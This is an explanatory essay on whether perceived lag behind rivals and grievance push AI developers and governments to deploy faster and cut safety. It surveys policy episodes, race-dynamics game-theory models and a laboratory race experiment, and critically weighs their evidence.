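# How Perceived Lag and Grievance Affect the Pace and Safety of AI Deployment

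## What being behind and being wronged mean in AI competition

Companies and governments often explain a decision to move faster on artificial intelligence by saying that a rival is ahead, is catching up, or got its position unfairly. On May 21, 2026, for example, President Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony. The order would have created a voluntary framework for AI companies to share new models with the US government before releasing them, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026).

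Statements like this raise the questions of whether beliefs about rivals change how fast people build and release AI, and whether safety suffers when they do. The evidence comes from economics, psychology, history, international relations and the record of AI companies. Much of it concerns wars, arms races and laboratory games rather than AI.

### Terms

*Perceived lag* is the belief, true or false, that one is behind a rival or that the rival is about to pull ahead. Trump's remark fits the second part of this definition because he was worried about losing a lead. OpenAI, a frontier developer (a company that builds AI models at or near the highest current capability), is an example of the first part. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3.

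A *measured gap* is the distance between rivals on a stated measure, such as the months between comparable scores on a standard test. Its size depends heavily on the measure chosen. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 70 percent and China's at about 10 percent, yet describes the gap between the two countries' best models as already marginal for many practical uses. A country can perceive a lag even when the measured gap is in its favour, as the United States did in the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s. Perceived lag and measured gap can also agree. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defence think tank, says China "correctly understands" that it is behind in several critical areas.

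*Grievance* is a party's belief that a rival gained or kept its position unfairly, or is denying the party a position it deserves. A party in the lead can also have a grievance. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts the American developer Anthropic's complaint that three Chinese companies copied its models' abilities through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

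*Safety practice* covers what a developer or state does to limit harm: testing, safeguards, security, outside review, and delay when these are not ready. In a *race to the bottom*, each competitor cuts safety because others do, and all of them end up worse off. In a *security dilemma*, steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. The dilemma is worst when outsiders cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones, as is often the case with general-purpose software.

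### Three separate claims

Arguments about AI competition tend not to distinguish between three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that beliefs about rivals speed up development, that faster development reduces safety, and that grievance has an effect that lag alone does not.

OpenAI's code red gives some support to the claim that perceived lag speeds up deployment, but it leaves the effect on safety open. According to Fortune, Altman's memo moved resources to ChatGPT by delaying other projects, including the company's advertising plans. Ten days later, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters the release was not a direct result of the code red. The episode is fairly good evidence that a rival's product redirected effort and weaker evidence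 that it hurried a release. On its own, it doesn't show whether testing suffered, because the extra effort may have come entirely from advertising.

Speed reduces safety only if safety work uses time or money that would otherwise go into capability. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) state this assumption in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They also ask why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability law and customers penalize those companies for safety failures. They expect these forces to be weaker in AI, where buyers cannot easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. The loss of safety would then depend on institutions as well as on rivalry. Some officials openly accept less safety in exchange for speed.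 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people intend.

The claim about grievance is the hardest to test because being behind tends to cause grievances. OpenAI was behind after Gemini 3 but had no obvious grievance, and Anthropic had a grievance against companies it was ahead of. But a Chinese laboratory that is behind and blames US export controls (legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China) has both, so observers cannot tell from its conduct alone which one matters. A fair test would compare parties that are equally far behind, only some of which feel wronged.

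### From belief to decision

A belief about a rival can lead to a riskier decision by at least three routes.

One effect of being behind is an incentive to take risks for a chance to catch up. Askell and colleagues describe how this works among companies that each value first place above second and second above third. If one company cuts its safety spending to go faster, its expected rank rises and the others' ranks fall, so they cut too. The companies end up in roughly the order they would have had anyway, but with more dangerous products. In the extreme, they cut until winning is barely worth it. This can happen without anyone being angry or mistaken. The same logic can apply to states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI system if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

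Emotion and status can also lead a party that is behind to take risks. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed that losses hurt more than gains gratify, and that states therefore go to war more often because they fear what will happen if they do not fight than because they hope for victory. His *War and Misperception* (1988) gives the example of Japan's attack on Russia in 1904. The Japanese army put its chances at fifty-fifty and the navy expected to lose half its ships, but Japan attacked because its military position was getting worse. A humiliated company or government might likewise accept odds that it would refuse if it were comfortable. However, Jervis thinks such a gamble can be rational if losing would not be much worse than giving in, so boldness in a party that is behind does not prove that it acted out of emotion.

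The last route is justification, in which people cite a rival to defend a choice they wanted for other reasons. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples. According to the New Yorker, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an AI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up; one official later concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch". Companies have also used the premise of a race with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls to stay ahead of China, while the chipmaker Nvidia said that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company's business, though Transformer acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe in the race.

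Timing can show that a reason given for a decision was added afterwards. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, later cited R1 as proof that the repeal was right. R1 may have strengthened the case for the repeal, but it is very unlikely to have caused it.

The routes predict different behaviour, at least in principle:

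| What happens | Incentive | Emotion and status | Justification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The party learns that its rival is not ahead | It takes fewer risks | It calms down slowly, if at all | It keeps the decision and finds another reason |
| First place becomes less valuable | It takes fewer risks | It changes little while the humiliation lasts | It changes little |
| The gap stays the same but now looks unfair | It changes little | It takes more risks | It changes what it says more than what it does |
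| Private records come to light | They contain estimates of rank and time saved | They dwell on loss, insult or prestige | They show that the party wanted the choice before the rival moved |

Real cases are rarely this clear. Even the cancelled signing in May 2026 has a competing explanation. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites some sources who said that several technology executives could not attend. Jervis adds that historians have to separate what leaders believed from what they wanted others to think they believed, and that some leaders form a belief only afterwards, to fit what they have already done. Leaders can come to believe their own excuses this way, and those beliefs can then influence their next decision.

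### When fear of a rival is a mistake

Even if the fear is sincere, whether it is sensible depends on the rival. Jervis's contrast between two models of conflict is useful here. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture note on his work, briefly defines both.

In the *spiral model*, a state punishes or threatens another in the false expectation that the other will behave better. The target becomes angry or frightened and grows more aggressive. The first state concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder, until two states with only minor differences are close to war. In the *deterrence model*, a state makes concessions in the same false expectation. The other side decides that its threats worked and demands more. It may also dismiss later warnings and go too far. The spiral model therefore calls for conciliation, while the deterrence model calls for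 firmness.

In AI competition, chip controls are a form of punishment and a unilateral slowdown looks like a concession. Suppose an American official opposes a testing requirement for fear that China will overtake the United States. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's main AI strategy, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. If that reflects Beijing's aims, the official is making a mistake, because American acceleration mainly gives Beijing a reason to accelerate too. The National Institute for Public Policy instead describes a China that gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. If that is accurate, the official is being prudent. The official's fear is the same in both cases, so whether it justifies opposing the requirement depends on China's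 intentions. Jervis warns that a state's intentions may be impossible to determine even after the event, with every record open.

Jervis thought that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders assume that others can see their peaceful motives, and they notice a new weapon more readily than a quiet withdrawal. This is a reason to suspect that AI fears are exaggerated, but it doesn't show that they are. Visible escalation doesn't settle whether they are, either. The United States and Japan exchanged ever harsher measures before Pearl Harbor, and in Jervis's reading the exchange mostly revealed goals that were already incompatible. A spiral can also start without any misperception. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera distinguishes spirals that grow out of the security dilemma, in which a state knows what it is doing.

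The lecture note also suggests that firmness is more dangerous, and conciliation safer, when the other state believes its claims are legitimate, even if they are not. If so, grievance might matter because pressure that would restrain a rival that does not feel wronged could provoke one that does.

### Whether there is a race at all

Talk of an AI race can do harm whether or not a race exists. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the dangers of the race narrative from those of an actual race. The dangers they name include cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. They also acknowledge that the talk had some basis, since research groups were competing for scarce talent and China had announced its ambition to lead. The distinction matters for policy because changing the language could reduce the dangers of the narrative without reducing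 those of an actual race. In one example of the narrative's effect, reported by Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the new US AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

Arbel and Tokson, two law professors writing in Lawfare in May 2026, go further and reject the idea of a race altogether. They argue that AI has no endpoint comparable to the Moon landing in the space race. They also argue that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up tends to speed up its followers too. OpenAI kept its methods quiet when it released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The release still proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last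 for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking equipment, but attribute those to factories, capital and craft knowledge that are harder to copy. They also call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires, and say that it can give laboratories an excuse for neglecting safety.

Arbel and Tokson's case is weakest where AI begins to improve itself, because a developer that reached that point first might pull away for good. They answer that diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity would let others catch up, and much of the disagreement depends on that forecast. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* notes that it mattered enormously who built the atomic bomb first during the Second World War, but that it is less clear that coming second or third mattered as much in the Cold War.

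The competition is real even without a finish line. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* criticises the race narrative but accepts that the rivalry with China and its risks are real. That does not settle how fast to go. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that acceleration could make the world more stable by shortening the ambiguous period before AGI in which states are likely to miscalculate. Dung's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) responds to the general case for racing, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe and that cooperation could also keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

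Companies may feel pressure to hurry even in a race with no endpoint. Askell and colleagues describe a "perpetual R&D race", in which companies compete to stay ahead rather than to reach a final goal. As long as being first brings at least a moderate advantage, each company still has a reason to hurry, especially when the gap is small. A front-runner with a wide lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. The leaks that Arbel and Tokson describe would then reduce the pressure by making the lead worth less, but also add to it by keeping the rival close behind.

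## Formal models of how a gap between rivals affects safety

Economists and political scientists have used game theory to work out how much safety a front-runner would give up to stay ahead of a close rival, assuming that everyone pursues their own interests and expects the others to do the same. The models are useful for finding out which assumptions lead to which conclusions, but much less useful as forecasts, because some key quantities, such as how much a company minds losing, are guesses.

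### A leader, a laggard and a gap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone.

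A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster that harms everyone at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity* toward its rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The model has no separate term for grievance, but enmity is the closest to it, since a team that feels cheated probably minds losing more.

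Take two teams that both know both capabilities, and suppose the leader has chosen safety s. The laggard can respond in two ways:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's project succeeds with probability s, so the laggard's expected payoff is s(1 − e).
- It can undercut the leader. To make up the gap in capability, it has to set its own safety just below s − gap. It then wins, with an expected payoff of just under s − gap.

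The laggard gains nothing by undercutting as long as s − gap is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ gap/e. The leader's payoff from winning is s, so it chooses the highest s it can without losing the race. This is the smaller of 1 and gap/e, which is the formula in the paper.

With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster increases to 70 percent, even though the gap is the same. At any enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can maintain complete safety.

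*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) derives the same formula as a special case of a broader model. It also derives the laggard's safety, which is (1 − e) × gap/e, or 0.2 in the example with enmity (e) of 0.6. The laggard loses, so its low safety never causes a disaster directly. But if the leader raised its safety above 0.5, it would lose to a laggard with safety of 0.2.

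Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, but the derivation above uses only the laggard's. If only the laggard came to feel cheated, the team that cut safety would be the leader.

The leader's choice also depends on how large it believes the gap is. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider mistaken beliefs, so the following example uses their formula but is not one of their results. In this example, the true gap is 0.3, enmity is 0.6, and the laggard knows the true gap and foresees what the leader will do.

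| Gap the leader believes in | Leader's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (too small) | 0.17 | Leader | 83% |
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.50 | Leader | 50% |
| 0.5 (too large) | 0.83 | Laggard, with safety just under 0.53 | 47% |

A leader that wrongly thinks its rival is close gives up two thirds of its safety unnecessarily, because it would have won anyway. If it instead wrongly thinks the rival is far behind, it loses the race, but the chance of disaster stays about the same. The two mistakes are almost equally bad for the leader, whose expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.17 or 0.21, but wrongly thinking the rival is close is far worse for everyone who only wants to avoid a disaster. That mistake is also harder to notice afterwards, since a leader that cut safety and won can easily conclude that it won because of the cuts.

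### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Their model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The higher µ is, the more capability matters compared with what a team can gain by cutting corners. With n teams and no information, every team sets its safety at µ/(en), where e is the level of enmity between teams. If each team knows only its own capability x, it sets its safety at x/(en − e + 1). Safety is capped at 1 in both cases.

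These are the chances of disaster that the paper's formulas give in three cases:

| Case | No information | Each team knows only its own capability | All capabilities are public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The danger comes from near-ties when capabilities are public. If capabilities are private, only weak teams cut corners, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. As µ rises, this becomes rare faster than near-ties do, so public information is the worst case in the top row. In the bottom row, where capability matters little and enmity is moderate, public information is safer than private.

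Adding teams increases the danger if every team's capability is public or if no team knows even its own. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger when µ is high, because the winner among many teams is less likely to have low capability.

Emery and colleagues object that the slightest advantage guarantees victory in this model. Real research involves luck, so they add a parameter m for *decisiveness*, which is how reliably a small lead in performance produces a win. The original model is the case where m is infinite. In their simulations with µ at 1.44 and e at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, public information is safer, because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less hard, and this outweighs the harm done when rivals learn they are nearly tied. The journal version, *Uncertainty,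 Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), keeps the finding that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

Emery and colleagues suggest that the AI race is more decisive if progress comes mostly from adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive if researchers are still unsure which methods will work. They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Total risk then rises as the losers' systems contribute more to the danger, partly because laggards cut corners most and partly because each team leaves safety to the others.

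So believing that it is behind can affect a party in opposite ways. Emery and colleagues note that a party that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, while one that learns it is far behind may stop competing for the prize. They credit the point about overestimation to earlier work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, although in the main model of that work's 2022 version, each state can see exactly how much the other knows. The point about giving up comes from a 2019 model by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, in which laggards who don't know their rivals' progress work harder than laggards who know they are behind.

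### Laggards that give up and laggards that gamble

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wider gap always makes the winner safer when capabilities are public. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a different conclusion because in their model the race unfolds over time and the laggard has a real chance of winning.

In one model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, and each has three possible levels of knowledge. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster. At the top level of knowledge the technology is safe, so both states would prefer to reach that level before deploying. But each fears that the other will deploy sooner.

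Stafford and colleagues compare the laggards to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is hopelessly behind gives up, and one who is neck and neck has little reason to cheat because they might win honestly. The danger comes from a runner who is behind but could still win by taking a short cut. A state in that position has to use everything it knows to stand a chance, but it knows too little to do so safely. If it caught up, it could achieve the same performance with less risk.

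Which of these happens depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the laggard's less advanced technology would work. For a certain range of the model's other settings:

- If the product is high, the laggard gambles, and the race is more dangerous with a gap than with a tie.
- If the product is in the middle, the laggard waits until it has caught up. The tie is then the more dangerous state.
- If the product is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe.

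The leader may also cut safety. If it expects the laggard to gamble, it can deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In a variant of the model where an accident harms only the state responsible, this motive disappears, but the main results about gaps and ties still hold. Enmity is the only factor that never lowers the risk; it either raises it or has no effect.

Better safety research can also increase the overall danger. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions whenever they can if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, only the laggard holds back, and above 20 percent both do. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make disaster more likely by tempting both states to deploy. This happens less at high enmity, when the states may already be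 reckless.

Stafford and colleagues' results differ from those of the earlier model because they allow a lucky laggard to win and assume that a state with more knowledge can build the same technology more safely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the rival with the better score always wins, so a losing laggard never deploys anything. Under Stafford and colleagues' assumptions, everyone could become safer if a frustrated laggard got help catching up, or if the leader got help pulling so far ahead that the laggard gave up. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as a general rule, and think that reducing enmity may work better.

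### More firms, and races that nobody wants to win

Firms can face pressure to cut safety even when none of them is behind. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms makes the firms favour speed and raises the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article by the policy school UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

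Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the same cutoff. Below it, firms become safer because they can put resources into both speed and safety. Above it, the extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a market with few firms and improve it in a market with many.

Strategic preemption, moving early to deny a rival the prize, leads to a similar trap. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when the winner takes nearly all the gains but everyone shares the catastrophe, racing stays rational even if the risk is existential. It proposes legal liability that makes unsafe deployment costly for a firm beforehand.

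Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much of the speed of AI development comes from rivalry. In the model, three laboratories go through a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, it would last 69 months and the probability would fall to about 4 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results describe that scenario and do not estimate the real danger.

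Gan separates two reasons for racing. Each laboratory wants the prize for arriving early, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. If the catastrophe probability at full speed is 75 percent, removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90 percent of the difference in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If it is 25 percent, removing the contest first closes 69 percent. Removing the contest after the other cause closes a smaller share.

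In an ideal form of open source, where every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, none can be ahead or behind, and the race slows to the coordinated pace. This is the limiting case of the leaks that Arbel and Tokson describe. Real leaks are slower and incomplete, so they may leave a large enough prize for laboratories to keep racing.

The two models differ somewhat on what one careful firm can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to go slowly can lead competitors to slow down too and leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly in response, so one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

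### Waiting for a rival to go first

A laggard may also prefer to stay behind for a while. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can either deploy an AI product now or test it privately and deploy later. Deployment reveals whether the product is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one. Because both firms build on similar technology, each learns something about its own product from the other's experience, but the firm that deploys first keeps more than half of the market later.

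Some invented numbers, put into their payoff rules, show what this does. Suppose a safe product earns 1 per period from the whole market, an unsafe one costs 4, and the chance that it is unsafe is 30 percent. The two products are either both safe or both unsafe, private testing is perfect, and a firm that deploys first keeps 90 percent of the market. One firm's expected payoffs over the two periods are:

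| | Rival waits | Rival deploys now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm tests and waits | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Firm deploys now | 0.13 | 0.10 |

If each firm expects the other to wait, both wait and earn 0.35. If each expects the other to deploy, both deploy and earn 0.10. The technology and the market are the same in both cases. Choi and colleagues call the worse outcome a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out", and it is probably the clearest case in these models where a belief about a rival is enough to cause haste. The outcome is also sensitive to how much of the market the first mover keeps. If that share were only 80 percent, a firm that waited while its rival deployed would earn 0.14, more than the 0.10 from deploying too, and the worse outcome would disappear.

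If the first mover keeps 80 percent but private testing reveals nothing, the follower can do better than the leader. One firm deploys alone and expects to earn 0.06, while the other waits to see what happens and expects 0.14.

Choi and colleagues find that the effect of competition depends on how likely the product is to be unsafe. When the probability is low, competition causes a race to the bottom. At higher probabilities, it causes less early deployment than would maximize the firms' joint profit. At still higher probabilities, it makes no difference because neither firm would deploy early anyway. If the possible harm to society is large, the best outcome for society will often be that neither firm deploys early. The incentive to wait also depends on the harm being survivable, since a firm can't learn from a catastrophe that destroys both it and its rival.

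### Leaders that let a rival catch up

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when a leader would pause voluntarily. Two firms choose how fast to develop, while outside research raises the safe level of capability at a steady rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it can happen only when the more advanced firm exceeds the safe level. In the cooperative pattern they describe, the follower develops at full speed, while the leader pauses at some point and lets the follower catch up. Both then advance only as fast as the safe level rises. The follower's speed does no harm here because it does not raise the highest capability either firm has reached.

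Whether firms can sustain a shared slowdown depends on the risk of disaster. At low risk, they can't. At high risk, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because a leader gains from at least a short pause even if its rival never slows. In between, either racing or a shared slowdown can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, a leader facing a rival determined to race earns about 1.5 percent less by pausing than by racing. That loss is enough to make it race, even though both firms would prefer to slow down together. If safety research is far behind, the leader races regardless, because it would lose too much by waiting.

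In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide its internal models until release can build a lead before its rival responds, so in the middle range firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short. Secrecy has the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams are safest when they know nothing, because those teams choose their safety level once and can use information only to decide how hard to compete. Fudenberg and Koh let firms react to each other, so firms can also use information to match a rival's restraint.

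*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models distrust between firms. Stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. In one case, each firm would like to stop if the other did. If trust is low enough, two firms that are both willing to stop will still race until disaster, but this becomes unlikely when trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

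### When lag raises risk, and what safety costs

The models disagree about lag mainly because they make different assumptions about what a laggard can do.

| Effect of the gap | Conditions | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A small gap makes the leader cut safety | Capabilities are public and the higher score wins for certain | Armstrong and colleagues |
| A gap makes the laggard reckless, and perhaps the leader too | Enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a fair chance of working | Stafford and colleagues |
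| A gap lowers risk | The laggard gives up, or waits until it knows more | Stafford and colleagues; Emery and colleagues |
| The follower prefers to stay behind for a time | It can learn from the leader's deployment and won't lose too much of the market | Choi and colleagues |
| The leader pauses until the follower catches up | Disaster is likely enough, safety research is close behind, and the leader expects the follower to cooperate | Fudenberg and Koh |

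All of these models share the assumption, which Askell and colleagues state, that more safety means less speed. In some models, safety uses up resources or lowers a team's score, and in others a firm has to wait for knowledge to arrive. The amount of speed lost matters a great deal. In the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If it reduced speed by only half a unit, the laggard would have to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, so the leader could maintain twice as much. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety would rise from 0.5 to 1.

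## Experiments on people who are ahead or behind

Players in formal models always work out their best response to a rival, but real people often don't. Economists have therefore run experiments on tournaments, contests in which the reward depends on rank, to see how people behave when they lead or trail. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) designed such an experiment around the choice between speed and safety.

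### A race for small stakes

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant ran a company in a "technological race" against one other person. The instructions referred to technology in general rather than AI. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development, under these rules:

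- A Safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an Unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps.
- If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it had a 20 percent chance of ending, so the expected length was nine rounds.
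- The player with more steps at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2. Tied players got 50 each.
- A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The following table gives the expected earnings in a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Unsafe.

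| Player's choices | Result | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always Safe | Loses by 4.5 steps | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | Ties | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe once, then Unsafe | Loses by half a step | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |

A player who always chooses Safe gets 0.6 in each of nine rounds, or 5.4 in total. A player who always matches the rival gets 2 per round plus half the prize, a total of 68 before multiplying by the chance of avoiding a setback. Matching always beats staying Safe, but only slightly when the maximum risk is 90 percent. At that level, losing narrowly is better still, because losers cannot suffer a setback.

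Always choosing Safe is also a poor strategy against a careful rival. If both players choose Safe in all nine rounds, each expects to earn 59. A player who instead chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step and expects about 99, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, because one Unsafe choice in nine rounds brings only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

### What the players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected players' general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they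 did so.

Players in the group with a 10 percent maximum risk chose Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that the level of risk matters, because the researchers added that group later and its members were different. About 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent of the group with a 60 percent maximum risk. In regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups are not significant.

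The findings about rivals come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing that their hypotheses had failed. In these analyses, the strongest predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's choice in the previous round (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002 in the fullest regression). For a player who had just chosen Safe and would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised that chance to about 65 percent.

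The evidence on being behind is much weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han ran two full versions of the regression, one of which also took account of each player's first choice. The effect of position was significant in that version (−0.296, p = 0.048) but not in the other (−0.238, p = 0.113). The negative sign means that players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often. However, this coefficient applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Adding the regression's interaction terms gives the effect in the other cases:

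| Previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead on the log-odds of choosing Unsafe |
| --- | --- |
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 |
| Player chose Safe, opponent chose Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Player chose Unsafe, opponent chose Safe | +0.170 |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 |

After a player chooses Unsafe, the direction reverses, and being further ahead is associated with more Unsafe play. In the simpler regressions, which estimate one average effect for all cases, the coefficient is also positive (0.065 or 0.106) but not significant at the 5 percent level. The paper's title, which states that falling behind drives unsafe development, therefore overstates its results.

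Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, but this follows from the rules. Both players play the same number of rounds and only an Unsafe choice gains extra ground, so whoever chooses it more often wins. This also makes the effect of position hard to interpret, because the players in front are mostly those who were already more willing to take risks. An experimenter could separate the effect of position from that of temperament by putting randomly chosen players behind.

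Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the extra risk-taking of players who were behind to a fear of falling behind. The payoffs are a simpler explanation, because they give even a player who feels no fear a reason to play more safely when leading than when hopelessly behind. An Unsafe choice always earns 1.4 more in the current round than a Safe one. A player who is certain to lose can take that money at no risk, while a leader who takes it increases the chance of losing everything.

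The effect of the opponent's last move is more robust, but it also depends on the method. In the preregistered regression, which allows for some pairs playing Unsafe more than others throughout, the effect is about half as large and narrowly misses significance (0.282, p = 0.057). The strongest predictor in that regression is the player's own last move, with players who had just chosen Unsafe tending to switch to Safe.

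Other research makes the copying more believable. In tournament experiments by Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015), the amount of risk competitors took in a round depended strongly on what the previous round's winner had chosen. Participants took less risk when the researchers stopped telling them what winners had chosen, and when there were fewer contestants. This suggests that people treat a successful rival's gamble as a guide to what they should do, but it does not show whether they are defending their position, imitating success or getting even. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, a player loses 0.4 units in any round in which the opponent chooses Unsafe, so some players may have been retaliating.

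### A model of copying

To interpret their results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies. One always plays Safe and one always plays Unsafe. The other two copy the opponent's previous move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Players in a simulated population imitate strategies that earn more, while random changes keep all four strategies in the population.

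When imitation is strong, always playing Unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10 percent, starting with Unsafe and then copying dominates at 60 percent, and starting with Safe and then copying dominates at 90 percent. A player who uses this last strategy against an aggressive opponent stays half a step behind for the whole race and never faces a setback.

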